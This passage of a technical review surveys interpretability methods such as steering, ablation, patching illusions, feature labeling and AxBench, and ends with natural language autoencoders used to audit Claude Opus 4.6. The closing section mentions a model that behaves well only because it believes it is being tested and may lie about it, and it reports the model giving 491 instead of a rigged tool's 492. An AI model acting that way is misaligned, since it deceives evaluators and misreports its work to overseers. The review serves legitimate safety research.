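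None of the edits tested the direction that the probe found. The steering direction separates detected hazards from missed ones, and its cosine similarity with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50. The concept edits changed a different model. These experiments show that certain edits corrected few errors, but not whether Qwen's output depends on the information the probe used.

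Feature steering may have failed for several reasons. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 62,662 hidden states, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. The autoencoder should describe each state with a few active features, but it used 1,455 on average. Almost a quarter of the features were associated with hazards, so the 20 the researchers chose may not have represented hazards specifically. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But the edit changed none of the 144 classifications, even with random features, so it may also never have taken effect. Comparing the token scores with and without the edit would distinguish these explanations.

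The small changes at strength 1 may be noise. The original run sampled Qwen's tokens, but the direction-steering runs always used the most probable token. If the counts compare the steering runs with the original, some assessments would have changed without any edit. This could explain why a random direction corrected seven cases and made seven correct ones wrong.

### A direction for giving in to objections

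Some edits may fail because they use a poor direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, replied to correct answers with objections such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong answer.

The researchers used questions on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the model's average hidden state when it resisted from its average when it gave in. They averaged these differences to get one direction and tested it on questions they had left out. Before collecting data, they had decided to call a direction usable only if its AUC was at least 0.70 and clearly above the results for shuffled labels. No model below 7 billion parameters had a usable direction, but all three larger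 models did.

They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models. The table shows how often each model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUC of the direction | Before ablation | After ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | 21.9% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | 22.6% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
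| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | 13.0% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the output. The Qwen-1.5B direction was statistically significant, but ablating it had no detectable effect, so a significant probe result is not enough to expect one.

Three models are too few to establish the broader pattern. The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as Qwen-7B's. Only the contrast between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is reasonably clear, and those models differ in much more than their directions' AUC. The 14B model, with an AUC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers had reached their spending limit.

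They also did not ablate random directions in Qwen-7B, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model generally. The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection. Each question came with one objection of each of four types, so whenever a model gave in to one objection and resisted another on the same question, the two were of different types. Even if the whole reduction came from removing what the direction represents, the ablation removed only about a quarter of the behaviour.

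### Backups that hide an effect

An edit to the right place can also leave the output unchanged because another part of the network does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Input | Edit | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
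| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating A alone or B alone never changes the output, so a researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Another might switch off everything except A, find that the network still works, and report that A is the mechanism, but the same experiment would work equally well for B. The last row shows an interchange intervention, in which copying A's value from a run on input 1 into a run on input 0 changes the output. Doing the same with B also changes it, so each unit can affect the output on its own.

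In this example both units are always active, but language models also have backup components that become active only after an edit. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the hydra effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how later components that are normally inactive on a task can take over when a researcher ablates an earlier one. The output may therefore stay the same even if the model uses the ablated component in every ordinary run.

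An edit may leave the output unchanged because later components compensate for it, which is called self-repair. Researchers can test this explanation. If it is right, the later components' outputs should change when the researcher makes the edit, and ablating them as well should change the answer. Without such evidence, a researcher could use self-repair to excuse any failed prediction. When self-repair does occur, the unchanged output shows that the model can produce it without the edited component, but the model may still use the property that component carries.

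### Success through a route the network doesn't use

An edit can also have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number from input to output. Its hidden state has three units, (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit holds the number and affects the output. The first unit also holds the number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

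Suppose the network runs on an input of 1, so its hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in information from a run on 5, where the state is (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose the researcher instead patches along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), halfway between the first two units. The two original states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the first state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

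This edit also succeeds perfectly, although it does not alter the unit that carries the number. The first unit supplies the information that the input was 5, and the edit transfers it to the second unit, which changes the output. Patching either of these two units alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The prompt mentions Mary and John going shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads detect where the repeated name appears, and later heads use that information to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

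The researchers trained a direction in that feed-forward network so that patching along it would make the model prefer "John". They trained another in the residual stream, which carries the signal between the heads. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit margin for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
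|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward network: only the part that can affect its output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward network: everything | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward network, patching one direction had a substantial effect, but patching all of the activations slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the network's output also eliminated most of the patch's effect. Such parts can exist because the network turns 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on its output. The residual stream results passed both checks.

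Alternatively, the feed-forward network may carry two signals about the names that normally cancel, and patching one direction may separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they also found effective directions after replacing the network's weights with random numbers, so a direction can work without reflecting anything the network learned.

### Whether this is an illusion

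Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the method that trains such directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these results are facts about how networks represent information.

Their main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that does not affect the output and checks whether the effect persists. In the copying network, the output depends on 2h₂ + h₃, so a rise in h₃ can cancel a fall in h₂, and even the third unit therefore has such a part. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion under the test.

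The calculation depends on the length of the remaining part. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than 1 and say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the apparent illusion larger. In fact, rescaling restores the full output:

| Direction | Whole direction | Remaining part | Remaining part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, which carries the number | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between the first two units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

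Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps more of its effect than the genuine one, and with rescaling both pass the test, so in neither case does the test identify the illusion in the example built to illustrate it. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one, but the table shows that it isn't reliable on its own. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction in the small network is artificial, because it depends on the coordinates used to describe the hidden state.

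Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward network worked at all, since editing it changed only about 4% of answers. Measuring an effect by how much the margin between the right and wrong names shrinks can exaggerate it. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three components with effects this large could together reverse it.

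The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they changed about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the feed-forward network, so both groups find the signal in the same place. Researchers who require a patch to change the answer would have rejected the feed-forward direction. The illusion is more dangerous when a misleading direction does change answers. Makelov and colleagues report such cases for facts, such as a patch that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that this may only teach the direction to make the model repeat one answer. Training on many facts and testing on new ones would show whether the problem goes beyond overfitting.

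### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Work on permanently changing facts in a model supports the concern about misleading success. A method called ROME changes a feed-forward network's weights W to W + abᵀ, where the vector b is chosen to respond to a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the vector a to push the model towards a new answer. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that ROME works even in layers that, according to experiments meant to locate the fact, do not store it.

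Makelov and colleagues could closely reproduce ROME's effect in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing the hidden state along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, almost none of the effect remained. Every score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. ROME's weight change can therefore create a new route from the subject to the answer even if the layer had no role in recalling the original fact.

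A successful edit at a given layer does not show that the model stores the fact there. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not mind how the edit works.

### Edited states outside the normal range

In the copying network, the second unit was 0 for every input until the edit set it to 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that edits often create states that the network never produces itself. Suppose a network's normal states are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates can produce states outside nearly any shape except a box aligned with the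 axes.

In measurements on real language models, three common methods of editing internal states all produced states that differed from the normal ones by more than normal variation would explain. The methods were adding the difference between two averages, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values along trained directions.

An unusual state is often harmless. If the next layer ignores the change, the rest of the computation proceeds as before. The trouble starts when an edit activates part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with a hidden state of four numbers, (a, b, c, d), that feeds three units:

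- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if its units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two normal states. A researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each B state.

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
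|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Normal A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the answer A, but this doesn't show that the network uses this direction to tell A from B. The first edit works only by activating unit 3, which is zero for every normal input. Moving either edited state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest point between the two normal A states, makes all three units zero and returns the answer to B.

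Activating a silent unit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a third possible answer, C, and a signal for context, the first edit still produced A in some contexts. In others it produced C, although no normal state produces C there. A test limited to the contexts where the edit produced A would have missed this.

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that train the directions to edit. This training normally rewards only the predicted output. They add a penalty for the distance between each edited state and a target, the average of normal states with the values that the edit is supposed to produce. For example, if an edit should produce a state with "first name repeated" and "Mary", the target is the average state over ordinary prompts with those two properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the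 edited states closer to normal without making the interventions less accurate. In artificial tasks, the penalty also improved accuracy when the researchers applied the trained directions to new classes.

The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless departures because Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. It also requires normal examples with the right combination of values, which may not exist. If every doctor in the data is a man, as in the earlier example, a state that represents a female doctor will be unusual whatever the method, but a researcher needs that state to distinguish gender from profession. Keeping edits within the normal range can therefore bring back the problem of correlated properties that interventions were meant to solve.

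### Mappings that fit any explanation

Before swapping values inside a network, a researcher has to map its hidden state to the variables of a proposed explanation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when this mapping can be arbitrarily complex. According to Grant and colleagues' summary of the result, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear mapping can, under certain assumptions, match any proposed program to a network.

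The earlier network that adds three numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose it has a different hidden state for every input. A researcher who believes that one variable holds the sum of the first two numbers makes the same swap as before, which should give 12. A flexible enough mapping can look up any hidden state that leads to an output of 12 and return it. The prediction comes true, but so would predictions from the rival claim that the variable holds the sum of the last two numbers, or from any other claim about how the network adds. The mapping alone makes the output match the prediction, just as a flexible probe can compute a property that the model never computed.

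Testing on new inputs would expose a mapping that had memorized hidden states, but not one that had learned to do the calculation itself. Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes success more informative but misses variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. A researcher who reports a successful swap should therefore also report how flexible the mapping was and whether it supports rival explanations equally well.

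### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The most direct check on any of these methods is to apply it to a network that can't contain what the researcher is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper cites similar false findings from probes, sparse autoencoders, and methods that look for circuits or match programs to networks, when these were applied to random neural networks.

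Its own experiments concern probes. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, a probe could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from the word embeddings alone (an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

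A random network preserves much of the information in its input, so a probe can succeed without any learned computation in the network. Comparing it with the trained BERT measures how much training adds to what a probe can decode. The trained BERT may still use sentiment, because a model can use information that was already easy to decode from the words.

### Controls for editing experiments

The same few controls help to interpret an edit whether or not it changes the output:

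| Control | If the edit had no effect | If the edit had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | If they change the output, the edit reached it and the chosen direction is the problem | If they do as much, the effect is general disturbance |
| Several strengths | The edit may have been too weak | The effect should grow with strength before the text breaks down |
| Side effects on other tasks and cases | If these change, the edit took effect but missed its target | If these change too, the edit was not specific |
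| Comparison with normal states | An unusual state may have set off a backup | An unusual state may have activated a silent pathway |
| Untrained or partly random networks | A failure there too may mean that the method can't detect effects | A success there too says little about what the model learned |

Before interpreting the effect of an edit, a researcher needs to know how much the output changes without one. Aamir and Bin Adil found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the label of roughly one response in ten. A small number of corrected errors is weak evidence that an edit worked unless the edited and unedited runs use the same settings.

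Editing along a single random direction is a weak comparison for editing along a chosen one. In a model with hidden states of 768 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, so a random edit usually has little effect on the information the model uses. As with amnesic probing, editing along the chosen direction may have a larger effect just because that direction also captures correlated information. Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a stronger comparison because they come from the same hidden states and tend to follow the ways those states normally vary.

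The result can mislead if the edit is too weak or too strong. Basu and colleagues got their best result at the highest strength they tried, so a stronger edit might have corrected more hazards. But Grant and colleagues point out that some researchers multiply features by as much as 15. This probably takes the model far outside its normal range. Researchers can also check a result by reversing the edit. If removing a direction makes a model give in less often, adding it should make the model give in more often, which Aamir and Bin Adil propose to test.

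An edit's side effects can change what its success means. The triage results cover only hazardous cases, so an edit that made Qwen raise an alarm about every patient would have corrected all 79 errors without losing any correct detections. Counting false alarms among the 256 harmless cases would reveal this.

Random networks need some adaptation for editing experiments, because a fully random model has no sensible output to change. A researcher can instead randomize a single layer, as Makelov and colleagues did, and train a direction there in the same way. With B random versions, the significance of the original result is

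p = (1 + number of random versions with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1)

Twenty versions are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained layer.

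## Naming a feature by what triggers it or by what it makes the model say

Researchers can run careful controls on one direction at a time, but a sparse autoencoder for a single layer may have from 16,000 to more than 100,000 features, and each needs a label before anyone can use it. The label can describe either the texts that activate the feature or the words that the feature makes more likely. These often differ, so the dispute over internal states and outputs recurs for every feature.

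A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward network. At each token it computes a single number, its activity, and changes the hidden state by

change = activity × output vector

The text determines the activity, while the output vector is the same for every text. A sparse-autoencoder feature likewise has an activity, which the autoencoder computes from the hidden state, and a fixed direction, which researchers can use for steering.

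### Two ways to write a label

Researchers usually name a feature by what triggers it. They run the model on a large collection of text, pick out the passages where the feature is most active, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. This takes a lot of computing, and the label can depend on the collection. A feature that is never active in the collection gets no label.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two alternatives that use the output. One multiplies the feature's output vector v by the unembedding matrix, as if v were the model's final hidden state:

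token scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens then go to the language model that writes the label. This method takes one matrix multiplication, but it ignores what the later layers do to v. The other method, an intervention, holds the feature at a high activity while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' logits change the most.

One example is a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and that promotes words about war. Both descriptions are correct, but only the two together suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

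They scored each label with two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature is more active on the first five, on average, so it fails if the feature stays inactive on all ten. In the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature and with each of two random features, producing 12 short texts per feature. A judge model reads the label and picks the set of texts that matches it, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

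Across features from four models, trigger-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by large margins. Labels that used all three methods generally did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. The exception was the input test on Llama's neurons, where a more elaborate trigger-based method that writes several labels and keeps the best one did best.

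Part of the gain on the input test may come from the length of the labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. Length would not explain the gain on the output test, where they think concise labels are easier to match.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. For example, one feature was active on mentions of notable places and organizations but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose. The two labels probably disagree more often among features in general, because the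 comparison left out every feature with a label that failed a test.

Output-based labels can also describe features that seem dead because no text in the collection activates them. In some of Gemma 2's autoencoders, up to 29% of features were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the output-based labels and the tokens the features promote. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single ordinary token after the marker that opens a text. Such prompts are unusual whichever token they contain, so a comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how much the labels helped.

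### Choosing features that change the output

Someone who wants a model to write about apples would normally search the feature labels for "apple" and amplify the match. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often picks the wrong feature. They scored features in Gemma 2 in two ways, both based on the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes according to the unembedding matrix.

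The input score is the share of the feature's strongest trigger tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, then

output score = (1 − r/|V|) × p, minus the same quantity without amplification

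A token with a probability above one half always ranks first, so a high output score is close to being a probability.

| Tokens the feature promotes | Input score | Output score | What the model writes when the feature is amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of "primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 | "school school school" at high strength |
| Forms of "hair" | 0 | 0.808 | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |

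Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, while in the last third it was the other way round. Features in between scored low on both.

The input score measures whether a feature promotes the same words that activate it, not whether the feature has a clear trigger. A feature that is active on business news and promotes "war" would score zero, no matter how reliable its trigger was. The "hair" feature could also have a clear trigger, such as words that tend to come before "hair". Some of the split between the two scores is therefore expected, because a model rarely has to output a word again right after reading it.

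The few features that scored high on both input and output behaved consistently with this. When the researchers amplified one that promoted "contact", the model repeated "lenses", as if continuing from "contact".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores identify useful features. They steered the model with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many of the feature's 20 tokens appeared in each text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random did not produce this increase. Some of the increase came from selecting more features from later layers, where the average was already about 0.8. The score and the count also use the same 20 tokens, so a better test would have someone else choose the concept and judge the text.

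### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is such a test. It compares methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Methods that need training get 144 examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. The detection test also includes difficult negatives, which use a related word in another sense.

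For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the combined score is 0, so a model that repeats "hair" over and over scores 0 even though it mentions the concept. The researchers choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report results on the other half.

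Difference in means, which subtracts one average hidden state from another, was among the best methods at detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection or steering. The table shows steering scores for the 9B model, including those from a rerun by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
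| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In AxBench, prompting easily outperformed the other methods at steering. The results for difference in means show that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for producing it. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, trains one direction for both purposes and steered much better than difference in means.

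Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement in the autoencoder's scores, but they are comparing their filtered result with the original test. Compared with their own rerun, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from different instructions or an unstable judge. Each concept had only one feature, so discarding a feature also removed its concept. The filtered scores therefore cover only concepts with responsive features, while the other methods were tested on all the concepts.

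Some of the autoencoders' poor scores in the original test may also be due to how the features were labeled. AxBench took its concepts from existing labels for autoencoder features, which researchers usually write from the text that activates the feature. If a feature is active on business news but promotes "war", the judge looks for business news in the steered text, doesn't find it, and gives the feature a zero.

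Later work supports choosing features by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench that uses data from Stack Exchange forums, concludes that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. Neither result changes prompting's rank in the table, and prompting is probably the better choice for anyone who only wants a model to mention a concept.

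### A neuron that writes "John"

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed impossible to label, since the same neuron may be active on several unrelated kinds of text. Several groups revisited this judgment in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons control subject–verb agreement. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons are understandable as they are.

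*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons output. Its main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same for both. Its existing label, which another team generated automatically from the texts that activate it, does not mention John.

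The neuron promotes "John" when its activity is negative. If its output vector is w and its activity is −2, it adds −2w, which raises the scores of the tokens that w would lower. A label based only on the tokens that w promotes would therefore describe the opposite of what the neuron does.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. It allows for the layers between the neuron and the output. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) sets out the calculation. Replace the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t with a vector x, let the later layers run as usual, and call the final state at the same or a later token F(x). Then

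J = average of ∂F/∂x over many texts and pairs of tokens

effect of a small change d on the logit of token v ≈ W_U[v] · (J d)

where W_U[v] is the row of the unembedding matrix for that token. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the row for "John" is (0, 1), and the later layers on average swap the two numbers. A neuron that writes (1, 0) appears to have no effect on "John" if we apply the unembedding matrix directly, since (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0. The J-lens first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which gives 1.

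By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still have many unrelated triggers, as the "John" neuron does. The 1% figure depends on what counts as unrelated, and because J is an average, it can differ from a neuron's effect on a particular prompt.

The researchers therefore also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. When they switched neurons off, they usually had to change many before the model got a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact. So a neuron can write "John" in answer to the question about the Gospel without being necessary for the answer.

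### A clear trigger and no visible effect

Many features are active on an obvious kind of text but seem to do nothing when a researcher amplifies or removes them. The researcher may be looking for the wrong effect because of the feature's label. The "primary" feature has an output score of almost zero, yet strong amplification fills the text with "school". An output score that counts only expected tokens will miss such effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a more general measure, which adds up the sizes of the changes in every token's probability. It discards a feature if the total is below 0.01, the equivalent of moving half a percentage point of probability from one token to another.

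Some features that passed this filter still did not steer well. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of those at layer 20 and 46% of those at layer 36 needed stronger steering than any tested. The prompt may also matter, because a feature in the middle layers may act only in combination with other features, and the prompt "In my experience," is unlikely to activate those other features.

The feature may also be redundant, because several neurons can write the same concept or a backup can take over after an edit.

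Or the model may not use the feature's activity at all, at least when that activity is weak. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A label based on weak activity would therefore mostly describe responses that barely affect the model's predictions. The share of activations a model needs varies, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 models the same rise in error and found that the smallest Gemma 3 had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

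Output-based labels can go wrong in the opposite way, by describing an effect that never happens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large connections between components that are never active on the same text. Anyone reading the weights would think one drives the other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

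Features with similar descriptions can differ in what they do. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to be about blue, judging by the tokens they promoted, but the texts that activated one of them, and the features it influenced, were not specific to blue.

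### Using both descriptions

A complete label includes both the kind of text that activates a feature and the words the feature then makes more likely. Researchers need the trigger to predict when the feature activates and the output vector to predict its effect. For the war feature, a label based on the trigger lets a researcher predict which sentences activate it but not which words become more likely, while a label based on the output would lead them to look for the feature in text about military history.

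Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons can stand in for the neurons. They studied what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and had AI agents write the descriptions. Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The non-activating passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than AxBench's difficult negatives. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. The test checks the trigger and the output together, because a description that predicts the wrong activity will make the model's predictions worse.

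Choosing neurons by both what triggers them and what they make the model say also has some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons using the passages that activate them, their existing labels and their J-lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

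## Checking claims about internal states that a model does not report

Some claims about hidden states concern things that a model never puts into words. For example, a model might behave well because it believes it is being tested, without mentioning this belief. The test would then misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use, and the model's answers would not reveal the problem. Asking the model afterwards is a weak check, because it may work out from the finished conversation that this was a test, or it may lie. Written reasoning is also becoming less revealing, so researchers increasingly have to judge such claims from hidden states.

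### From a hidden state to text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in ordinary words. Each one consists of two language models that the researchers make from the model under study:

1. A verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which one hidden state takes the place of a token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs of explanation.
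2. A reconstructor reads only this explanation and produces a hidden state from it.
3. Training compares the result with the original state. It rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

The researchers measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average hidden state)

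An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect match.

This score does not reward an explanation for being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

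### Findings in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The table lists four findings, two from the audit and two from later experiments, with the evidence the researchers used to check each one.

| What the model did | What the explanations suggested | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Replied in Russian to a prompt in English | It took the user for a native Russian speaker | It still replied in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies |
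| Reported 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | It had worked out the answer before using the tool | A separate method, which traces the influence of features on the output, found that the model's own answer outweighed the tool's |
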